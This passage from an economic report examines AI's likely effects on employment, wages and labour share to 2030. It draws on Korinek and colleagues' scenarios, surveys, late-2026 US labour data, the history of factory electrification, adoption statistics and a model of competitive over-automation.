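| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other pay, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
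| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Based on the size of the American workforce in November 2026, cognitive employment would fall by about half a million jobs in the modest scenario, 4 million in the substantial one and 22 million in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, about 14 million more people would be unemployed than without AI, and the other 8 million or so would have found work elsewhere. Other occupations would have grown by only about 13 per cent, a third of what they would if workers could move freely. Pay in those occupations would rise so much partly because the people who might fill the jobs would still be looking for work or lack the skills.

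In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income is a quarter smaller than it would have been without AI, but the economy is a third larger, so total pay is almost the same. Owners of capital receive nearly all the extra income. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income. That is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, its main programmes for older people.

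Compensating workers is harder if AI replaces many of them without doing the work much better. Korinek and colleagues test a case that combines the substantial scenario's level of AI with the extreme scenario's automation and job-switching, and assumes that investors add little capital when returns rise. GDP rises by only 7.2 per cent, and restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 per cent of the gain. In the extreme scenario itself, average pay also depends on how readily investors add capital. It is 9.7 per cent higher than without AI under the main assumption, 9.2 per cent lower if investors are slow to add capital, and 30 per cent higher if they add as much as firms want at an unchanged return.

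Even the extreme scenario falls well short of AI that outperforms people at all cognitive work. It assumes that AI can affect 80 per cent of cognitive work and that people use it on 60 per cent of that. AI therefore takes part in 48 per cent of all cognitive work, and does 43 per cent of all cognitive work alone. If firms used AI alone for all cognitive work and no new human tasks appeared, every cognitive worker would need a job in the remaining occupations, which now employ 38 per cent of workers and would have to grow to 2.7 times their present size. A model fitted to ordinary job changes is of very little use for estimating how long that would take.

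### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues list many omissions, and several of them probably make the extreme scenario too mild. The scenarios leave out the further job losses that occur when people who lose their jobs cut their spending. They also assume that a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns the same as everyone there, although displaced workers in past studies lost 10 to 20 per cent of their pay, with the largest losses among those who changed occupation. Rapid advances in robotics, which could threaten the jobs that displaced people move into, are left out too. The scenarios stop at 2030 mainly because of this last omission.

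Other omissions could work in the opposite direction. The model leaves out the value of AI that people use at home and any improvement in machines that already did some tasks before 2024. Such improvement might raise growth and support the labour share. In the model, research adds little to growth by 2030 because new ideas do not make AI better at automating work. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of research's contribution is probably a lower bound.

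The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, politics, business cycles and financial crises, and it does not separate computing power from other capital. It omits differences in skill, age, region and employer within each group, so a software engineer and a receptionist in it have the same pay and the same chance of finding new work. This makes the model a poor guide to who loses most.

The model also assumes that every displaced worker goes on looking for a job, whereas in the past many have left the labour force altogether. Official figures do not count people as unemployed if they have stopped looking, so real displacement could raise unemployment by less than it does in the model.

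### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a new occupation. They then fed the answers into the model, rather than asking respondents to forecast unemployment.

The median respondent expects AI to do six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional by 2030. The tasks range from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. The median respondent also expects people to use AI for 40 per cent of what it can do, and displaced workers to take about eight months to find a job. Among the 3,259 people who answered every part, the median result is GDP 8.6 per cent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 per cent, close to the substantial scenario.

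That result is sensitive to the wording of the first question. Six of the eight tasks translate into 71 per cent of cognitive work, but when the survey asked cognitive workers about their own jobs, the median answer was that AI would be able to do the work that fills 27 per cent of their hours by 2030. Using that figure, AI would be able to do about 17 per cent of all work, which is below even the modest scenario. People may underestimate the threat to their own jobs, or they may know about parts of those jobs that no list of tasks includes.

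*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with staff at Anthropic, an AI developer. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. The two groups therefore disagree about unemployment largely because they disagree about what AI will be able to do. Anthropic's staff may be better informed because they see new systems early, but they may also expect too much because they do a lot of programming, where AI has improved fastest, and chose to work for a company that expects rapid progress.

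### What experts imagine and what they forecast

Participants at the 2024 Threshold 2030 conference described a much worse labour market than the extreme scenario does. They imagined that if AI surpassed people at all cognitive work, unemployment could reach 40 per cent, AI would displace almost everyone in cognitive fields, and the state would pay everyone a regular universal basic income. They expected jobs in transport and technology to go quickly, while most skilled manual workers and members of prestigious professions would keep their jobs and use AI to help.

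Their forecasts for 2030 were mild by comparison: 9 per cent fewer programmers, 6 per cent more physicians, a 2 per cent rise in global unemployment and a stable labour share. The participants were forecasting what they expected to happen, not what would happen under the scenario. Suppose someone gives the scenario a 5 per cent chance, and expects unemployment of 40 per cent if it happens and 5 per cent if it doesn't. Her average forecast is 6.75 per cent, and the outcome she thinks most likely is still 5 per cent.

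In a debate on labour's share of income, participants who expected little change argued that AI would spread slowly and that the share had stayed flat through earlier technologies, including the internet. The first argument is stronger, because Autor and Kausik's figures show that the American share fell markedly between 1987 and 2019.

A newer paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 about what would happen if AI advanced rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all industrial work faster than people. The median economist expects labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall in that scenario from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 59.1 per cent in 2030 and 55 per cent in 2050. The economists attribute about half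 of the long-run fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI. They are very unsure about 2050, with a range of 45.5 to 61 per cent.

In the survey's rapid scenario, the economists also forecast growth of 3.3 per cent and unemployment of 6 per cent for 2030 (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues has growth of 15.4 per cent and unemployment of 11.9 per cent, even though it assumes less capable AI and no advanced robots. Differences in adoption explain much of the gap. Korinek and colleagues assume that by 2030 people use AI for 60 per cent of the work it can affect, whereas the survey specified only what AI could do. Many of the economists expected firms to take years to use AI well, and shortages of power, chips and data centres to hold back growth.

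Economists who think large job losses are unlikely by 2030 can still want governments to prepare for them. In July 2026 hundreds of economists called for immediate action on AI's potential effect on the economy, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

### The American labour market in late 2026

The headline unemployment figures show no sign of widespread job losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that unemployment fell from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 to 4.0 per cent in November 2026. Among graduates aged 25 and over, who do much of the work that AI can affect, the rate fell from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent.

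Other figures in the same release are weaker. Participation fell from 62.5 to 61.8 per cent over the year, with little net change since January. The household survey counted about 120,000 fewer people in work than a year earlier, although the adult population had grown by 1.2 million. Unemployment fell because people left the labour force, and an ageing population could explain much of that. The separate survey of employers was more favourable, with an average gain of 67,000 jobs a month over the year to October, followed by a loss of 6,000 in November. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reported that economists found the November report confusing.

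Displacement might also show up in pay. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0 per cent over the year to November, while Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) put inflation at 3.8 per cent in October. Average real pay therefore fell slightly, but the average covers every occupation, and the fall could just mean that wages have lagged behind prices. A fall in pay for cognitive work relative to other work would be evidence of displacement by AI.

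Layoff announcements look more worrying. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. It counted 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, 41 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Technology companies announced 178,450 of them, up 16 per cent. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the year's cuts (21 per cent), 160 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

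These cuts are small beside ordinary turnover. In Korinek and colleagues' baseline for normal times, about 1.5 million Americans leave a job for unemployment each month, so eleven months of cuts blamed on AI equal roughly three days of normal job loss. Employers blamed AI for fewer than 1,400 cuts in October and 20,992 in November, which suggests that a handful of large announcements drives the total. But November's cuts came from a wider range of firms, including insurers and makers of consumer goods, and Inland News Today quotes Challenger's chief revenue officer as saying that these firms tie AI to long-term plans.

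An employer's stated reason is weak evidence, since blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to poor sales. Many economists called the AI explanation a smokescreen and attributed rising graduate unemployment to high interest rates, according to Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026). Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) also doubted that the labour data supported employers' claims. But announcements can also understate AI's effect, because they miss posts that employers leave empty. Cuts blamed on AI averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, while cognitive employment in the substantial scenario falls by an average of about 95,000 jobs a month up to 2030. Normal departures exceed that entire fall, so it could in principle happen without any layoffs.

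If employers shrink by not replacing people who leave, the young should suffer first, because they depend on new openings. The evidence so far points weakly in that direction. CFi.CN reports that several studies have found no mass unemployment from AI, but that large firms adopting it lay off relatively more people and early-career staff are hit harder. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted. They call the evidence on starting wages in occupations exposed to AI mixed, citing 2025 studies by Humlum and Vestergaard and by Azar and co-authors. Unemployment among graduates is low, but the figure covers only people aged 25 and over, so it misses most of those looking for their first graduate job.

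### Why quiet data fit both a small effect and a large one

Korinek and colleagues give two explanations for the quiet labour market. AI's effect may be small and stay small, or it may be at the start of something much larger. The growth curves in their model show why the data cannot yet tell these apart. They imply the following shares of all American work done with AI:

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
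|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

At the start of 2027, the modest and extreme scenarios differ by one percentage point of all work. Changes in interest rates, retirement and immigration obscure a gap that small. The low unemployment of November 2026 is good evidence that AI has not already displaced millions of people, but it is almost no help in predicting employment in 2030.

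The curves make the extreme scenario testable, but they are assumptions and don't make it any more likely. By the start of 2028, AI should be involved in about 7.5 per cent of all work on the extreme path and 2.2 per cent on the modest one. If the share is still near 2 per cent by then, the extreme outcome is very unlikely by 2030, though it could come later. The share of work that people hand to AI, the number of entry-level vacancies and the time laid-off office workers take to find a job should all change before layoffs and unemployment do.

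## Why businesses take years to adopt a capable technology

In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, people use AI for between 20 and 60 per cent of the work it can affect, up from about 10 per cent in mid-2026. The real figure depends on how quickly AI spreads, and earlier technologies such as electric power took decades to spread. Researchers disagree about whether AI that can take over a whole job would spread much faster.

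### What stands between a capable system and its use

The Threshold 2030 group on diffusion named four factors that would most directly affect how much cognitive work AI automates by 2030: access, regulation, implementation and cost. An insurer that wanted AI to settle household claims would have to deal with all four.

The group linked access to geopolitics and to the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which their developers control. If the insurer isn't allowed to send customers' records abroad, it may have to run a weaker open-weight model on its own computers.

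Regulation can slow the adoption of AI even where no law forbids its use, because someone has to pay for mistakes. If a human adjuster wrongly refuses a claim, the insurer is clearly responsible, but if an AI system does so, the insurer, the software supplier and the model's developer may each argue that another should pay. A cautious legal department can delay a system that works well until a contract or a court settles who is liable.

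The group listed people's trust in AI and how much job-relevant data is digital as implementation factors. The insurer's older policies may exist only on paper, and its adjusters may never have written down which builders inflate their quotes. Managers must also redesign the work, deciding who handles the cases that the AI refers back and how trainees will learn once AI handles the simple claims.

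The cost of using AI includes checking its work and paying for its errors. Suppose an insurance adjuster costs £40 per claim and makes a £2,000 mistake in one claim out of 100, for an average total of £60 per claim. An AI system that costs £2 per claim to run but makes the same mistake in one claim out of 20 costs £102 on average. If a person can catch four-fifths of the AI's mistakes for £10 per claim, the average falls to £32, so the insurer adopts the system and keeps some staff as checkers. Dropping the checkers saves money only once the AI errs in fewer than one claim in 160, compared with the adjuster's one in 100.

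A single unresolved problem can stop a project. If each of the four factors is favourable at 80 per cent of firms, independently of the others, all four are favourable at only 41 per cent.

### How electricity changed factories

The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors in 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) restates the argument, and *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what happened inside the factories that adopted electric motors.

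In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows alongside them. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

American manufacturers probably began to drive machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the direct saving was small.

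The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had been and put up lighter buildings. Unit drive usually cost more to install, because the motors needed five to seven times as much total capacity. But F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor who summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901, said that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

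| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | about 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | about half | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour in American factories rose by 87 per cent in the forty years to 1919 and by 72 per cent in the next ten. In 1929 the factories produced 64 per cent more than in 1919 with 5 per cent fewer hours of work. David found that this surge was strongly associated with the switch to unit drive, although other changes, such as the spread of the assembly line, probably helped too.

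The change took so long partly because owners had little reason to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked. One shoe factory in Maine was still using line shafts in 1962. The slow development of the electricity supply also caused some of the delay. According to David, the main components of a universal supply were ready only around 1902, and the real price of power fell by just 1.3 per cent a year in the decade before that. The productivity surge began about 17 years after 1902, which is a fairer guide to how long it takes factories to reorganise than the 36 years counted from 1883.

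### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics make a firm look less productive than it is while it reorganises, and more productive than it is afterwards. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) trace this to investments that accounts rarely record, such as new procedures and staff training. Statisticians count the wages for this work as a cost, but they do not count the improved organisation as output.

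Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each bring in £100,000 of sales a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers and redesign the firm's work around AI.

| Year | Workers serving customers | Sales | Value of redesign work | Official output per worker | Output per worker, counting redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | £10m | – | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | £9m | £1m | £90,000 | £100,000 |
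| 3 | 90 | £9m | £1m | £90,000 | £100,000 |
| 4 | 100 | £10.5m | – | £105,000 | £105,000 |

Official productivity falls by 10 per cent in year 2 and jumps by 17 per cent in year 4, although the true gain is only 5 per cent. Even that 5 per cent is a return on the £2 million of work done in years 2 and 3. Because nobody recorded this work as an investment, the gain appears in the statistics as technical progress.

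Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If a company's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they treat the difference as unrecorded assets. They calculate that counting the unrecorded assets associated with computer hardware and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2017. The method could overstate these assets if investors overprice technology shares or expect monopoly profits.

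The J-curve also makes it harder to judge AI from productivity statistics. Productivity could be weak in the early years because firms are making valuable changes that have yet to pay off, or because AI is not very useful. Direct evidence of how firms use AI is more informative.

### How many businesses and workers use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share that had rising from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. That is slightly faster than businesses expected. In the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23 per cent of those surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months.

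Other organisations count different things. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a survey of employees by the polling company Gallup, and *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study by Gallup and two other organisations. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of 38,375 American adults. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with payments made through Ramp, a business spending platform, and with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries.

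| Who is counted | What counts | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses | Used AI in the past two weeks | 21 Sept to 4 Oct 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses using Ramp | Paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| US employees | Use AI at work at least a few times a year | July to Sept 2026 | 53% | Kemp |
| US workers | Use AI for work at least monthly | Summer 2026 | 45% | Lazer and colleagues |
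| US employees | Use AI at least weekly | Published October 2026 | 28% | Chalfant |
| US employees | Use AI at work daily | July to Sept 2026 | 16% | Kemp |
| McKinsey respondents | Organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 4 May to 8 June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |
| McKinsey respondents | AI has had some positive effect on operating profit | 4 May to 8 June 2026 | 37% | Benaich |

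Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, attributes most of the differences between estimates of AI adoption to who is counted. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of American firms but employ only 27 per cent of workers, and large firms are the most likely to use AI. For example, an economy might have 99 firms with ten workers each and one firm with 1,000. If only the large firm has adopted AI, and a tenth of its staff use it, then 1 per cent of firms have adopted AI, 50 per cent of workers are at a firm that has, and 5 per cent use it.

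Samples can mislead too. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. That matches Ramp's figure, which covers businesses in Ramp's data and may not represent American business as a whole. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Allen adds that senior executives may feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

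Survey wording also has a large effect on reported adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". When it began asking about use in any business function, reported use in manufacturing rose by 159 per cent, according to Allen. Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that on 19 October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau began asking businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Later answers may not be comparable with the 24.6 per cent.

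Business use of AI is spreading faster than electric drive did, though the figures measure different things. If the Census figure kept rising by about seven percentage points a year, half of American businesses would be using AI by early 2030, whereas electric motors took about twenty years to go from 5 per cent of factory drive to half. The Census counts a business as a user if one person there has used AI in the past fortnight, while the electrification figures measure the share of power that was electric. A closer equivalent is Korinek and colleagues' estimate that people did 1.4 per cent of American work with AI in mid-2026.

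Other surveys also show that most use is light. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms use AI. The executives themselves use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten report no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, 9 per cent of workers account for more than half of the hours AI saves.

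Most firms have also changed little about how they work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 57 per cent of firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions, and that 66 per cent use it only to assist people with their tasks. Kemp reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how they collaborate. This resembles the early years of electrification, when manufacturers replaced the engine but kept the shafts. The working paper finds that firms are more likely to report job cuts when they use AI in more functions and invest more in their operations around it. After accounting for those two factors, it finds no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI in their own tasks. These findings are only correlations, and just 2 per cent of firms report any cuts.

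### Would a drop-in worker remove the delay?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. Methods can improve quickly, but adoption is limited by how fast people, organisations and laws can change. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because firms and regulators there need evidence of safety from real use, which takes time to collect.

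The opposing argument is that an AI system could be a drop-in worker, which would require no such changes. A remote employee already receives instructions by email, works in ordinary software and sends back documents. An AI system that could do the same would fit into a firm much as a new recruit does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a new technology would raise output immediately if firms did not need to transform their processes.

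I think the biggest weakness in citing electrification against this argument is that it offered much smaller direct savings. Manufacturers who changed only the engine gained little, but driving the machinery probably accounted for only about 5 per cent of their production costs, so halving that expense would have cut the total by 2.5 per cent. If an accounting firm spends 60 per cent of its budget on staff who do cognitive work, halving that expense cuts the total by 30 per cent, even if the firm changes nothing else. Redesign might bring further gains, but the firm wouldn't have to wait for them.

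A drop-in worker could also do much of the installation. It could turn paper files into usable data, connect old software to new, and interview staff about unwritten rules. In the J-curve example, AI might do most of the work of the ten people who spent two years on redesign, which would make the initial dip shorter and shallower. But it could not decide who is liable for its mistakes or give itself a licence, and managers would still need time to learn whether they could trust it.

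New firms could avoid old habits. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward with line shafts. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms are already more likely to use AI. If new firms started with 1 per cent of a market and doubled their combined share every year, they would have more than half of it within six years. Such growth is plausible in translation or bookkeeping, but much less so in hospitals or banking, where a newcomer needs licences, capital and a reputation.

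The adoption figures for 2026 cannot settle this dispute because they describe systems that are not yet drop-in workers. The slow adoption they show fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but their opponents would also expect it of AI that still needs supervision and redesign. The Government Office for Science expects barriers to adoption in every future it considered, and rapid adoption in most of them as systems become more autonomous and reliable.

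A better test would be how long it takes, once a system that can reliably do a whole job is released, for half the firms that employ people in that job to use it. If drop-in workers remove the delay, this time should shrink from many years to one or two as systems become more autonomous. Firms should also spend less on training, consultants and software integration for each pound they spend on AI, and should report higher profits without having reorganised. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, spending on training, consultants and integration should stay high, and profits should rise mainly at firms that have redesigned their work.

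Comparing new and old firms in the same industry would help to show what is slowing adoption. If new firms hand whole jobs to AI while established rivals with the same legal duties do not, the cause is probably old habits and systems, which competition could remove fairly quickly. If both are equally slow and the AI can really do the job, the cause is more likely to be law, liability or customers' distrust. Bookkeeping and auditing offer a similar comparison, because they need overlapping skills but the law usually requires a licensed person to sign an audit. A rise in the number of businesses that merely use AI would fit either explanation.

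## How far early adopters pull ahead, and why rivals feel forced to follow

The slower AI spreads, the longer an early adopter keeps its advantage over rivals. It can hold its prices and keep the savings as profit, or cut prices and take customers from its rivals. The extra profit pays for better systems, and the extra customers generate records of the AI's mistakes, which help the firm improve it. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that this feedback, along with the low cost of serving each additional user, may strengthen the firms that develop or acquire the best AI.

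Most firms rent their AI from a developer that sells the same model to their rivals, and firms that wait pay less. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) reports that an OECD price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. A firm that waited those 27 months could buy the same quality for about a fifth of the price, and could copy working methods that an early adopter had paid to discover.

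### A 30 per cent cost cut

Imagine ten accounting firms that each prepare 10,000 tax returns a year. Each return costs £90 to prepare and sells for £100. One firm adopts AI, which cuts its cost per return by 30 per cent to £63, and its rivals take a year to follow. Once every firm has adopted AI, competition pushes the price down until the margin is £10 per return again.

| Situation | Adopter's price | First adopter's annual profit | Each rival's annual profit |
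|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | £100 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| One firm adopts and keeps its price | £100 | £370,000 | £100,000 |
| One firm adopts, cuts its price and doubles its clients | £90 | £540,000 | £89,000 |
| Rivals adopt a year later, and the new clients stay | £73 | £200,000 | £89,000 |
| All ten adopt at once | £73 | £100,000 | £100,000 |

If all ten firms adopt at once, none of them gains anything, because their clients keep the whole saving of £2.7 million a year. A firm that adopts a year before the others makes up to £440,000 more than usual. After that, its only advantage is the clients it won, and it loses that too if they return to their old accountants. To stay ahead for longer, the firm has to keep finding savings before its rivals do.

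A firm that never adopts would lose £17 on every return at the new price, or £170,000 a year if it kept all its clients. Rivals therefore have to follow even when they expect no lasting benefit.

### Leading and lagging firms

Leads can last much longer than a year. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016) found that productivity had kept rising since the late 1990s at the most productive firms in OECD countries but not at the rest. Among the leading manufacturers it rose by 2.8 per cent a year, or about a third in a decade. This doesn't prove that any particular firm kept its lead, because firms can enter and leave the top group.

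Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2019), in *The Best versus the Rest*, found that the gap between the leaders and other firms remained after they accounted for capital per worker and for markups, the amount by which prices exceed costs. They connect it with winner-takes-all competition in information and communication services. OECD's *The best versus the rest* adds that the gap in total factor productivity grew much more in industries where governments had done least to open markets to competition. The tax-return example assumes that rivals catch up in a year. This evidence, all of which predates generative AI, suggests that they may not in industries sheltered from competition.

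Economists call a firm a superstar when it is so productive that it takes over much of its market. As a superstar grows, it can reduce its industry's labour share (the share of income paid to workers) even if no firm changes how it works. If the superstar pays 30 per cent of its income to workers and its rivals pay 70 per cent, the industry's labour share falls from 66 to 50 per cent as the superstar grows from a tenth of the market to half. AI could produce more superstars if a good system lets one company serve many more customers without hiring, or fewer if small firms can rent abilities that only large firms could afford before.

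### Whether adoption causes the lead

Firms now differ widely in how much they use AI. *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026) reports OpenAI figures on how many tokens, or fragments of text, OpenAI's models produce for business customers. The top tenth of firms used 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the median firm in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June. But a firm can use many tokens on work of little value, and OpenAI, which sells the tokens, gains when firms worry about falling behind.

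Whether small firms are catching up with medium-sized ones in AI use depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The small-business organisation ICSB reports in *SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026) that the share of small firms in OECD economies using AI rose from 7 to 17.5 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while the share of medium-sized firms rose from 13.6 to 29.5 per cent. The gap grew from 6.6 to 12 percentage points, but small firms' adoption rate rose from about half that of medium-sized firms to nearly three-fifths.

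None of these figures measures productivity, and even a productivity gap between users and non-users would not show that AI caused it, since well-run firms tend to adopt new technology first. For example, if firms with AI produce £80,000 per worker and firms without it £60,000, but the same two groups produced £76,000 and £58,000 before any of them had AI, then £18,000 of the £20,000 gap was already there. The remaining £2,000 is AI's effect only if output per worker would otherwise have grown by the same amount in both groups. A better test would compare branches of one company that received the same system at different dates, for reasons unrelated to their performance.

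Any average effect of AI on firms so far is probably small, as Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives suggests. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* notes that studies find gains on specific tasks, but that clear gains are hard to detect in official statistics, partly because adoption is uneven. A few firms could still be far ahead, but there is little evidence that AI is the reason.

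### The layoff trap

The tax-return example leaves out that workers are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) builds a model around this fact. In it, *N* identical firms in one industry simultaneously choose what fraction of their jobs to hand to AI. AI is cheaper than a worker, but each further job is harder to hand over. Total output stays the same. Laid-off workers recover only part of their income, so they buy less from the industry. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits there. The firms share the industry's revenue equally and can all foresee the result.

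The most profitable fraction for each firm to automate is

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*,

where *s* is the saving per job, *ℓ* is the spending that the industry loses per automated job, and *k* measures how quickly automation becomes harder. The firm counts only *ℓ*/*N* because the rest of the loss falls on its rivals. If the firms could decide together, they would count all of it and automate only (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

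If seven firms pay each worker £40,000 a year and AI could do the same work for £12,000, *s* is £28,000. If laid-off workers recover 30 per cent of their pay and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, *ℓ* is £14,000. With *k* at £40,000, each firm automates 65 per cent of its jobs, nearly twice the 35 per cent that would maximise their total profit. Profit per original job rises by £650 compared with no automation, about a quarter of the £2,450 gain at 35 per cent.

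Harsher assumptions turn this into a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by choosing an option that leaves everyone worse off when all choose it. Suppose there are only two firms and every job is equally easy to automate. Suppose also that workers spend all their pay on the industry's products and, once laid off, replace none of that income. The table gives the change in one firm's profit per job.

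| | Rival keeps its workers | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its workers | £0 | −£20,000 |
| Firm automates | +£8,000 | −£12,000 |

Each firm does better by automating, whatever its rival does, so both automate and both lose £12,000. A promise to hold back would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

More competition makes the problem worse in this model. With the figures from the seven-firm example, a monopolist would automate 35 per cent of jobs, because it would bear the whole loss of demand, while a very large number of competing firms would automate 70 per cent. More productive AI also widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly, because each firm tries to take customers from the others and none succeeds.

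Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job equal to the loss it causes rivals, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). In the seven-firm example the tax is £12,000, which reduces automation to 35 per cent. The revenue could pay for retraining, and the tax would shrink as more people found good jobs. A tax on profits would not work, because the choice that gives the highest profit before the tax also gives the highest profit after it. A universal basic income would support workers' living standards but would not change a firm's decision, because everyone would receive it whether or not the firm automated. Retraining and giving workers shares in their firms would both help, but would not solve the whole problem.

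The result depends heavily on how much laid-off workers would have spent in their own industry. Few accountants, for instance, spend half their pay on accountancy services. If the figure were 1 per cent, *ℓ* would be £280 and the firms would automate almost exactly the fraction that is best for them jointly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one industry also reduce spending in all the others, which makes the real problem larger. That is fair, but across the whole economy the money that firms save also becomes someone's income. They test the effect of this income by letting owners spend some of their profits in the industry. If owners spent half, automation in the example would fall only from 65 to 61 per cent, so the result still holds. But the model has no central bank, and its measure of welfare leaves out what people gain when more productive AI makes goods cheaper.

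The tax could also slow down useful automation if the government misjudged the labour market. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, automation would increase demand and the right policy would be a subsidy. Falling profits across an industry during mass layoffs would be the sign that automation is reducing demand, because cheaper production would normally raise profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement is not yet large enough for this to show.

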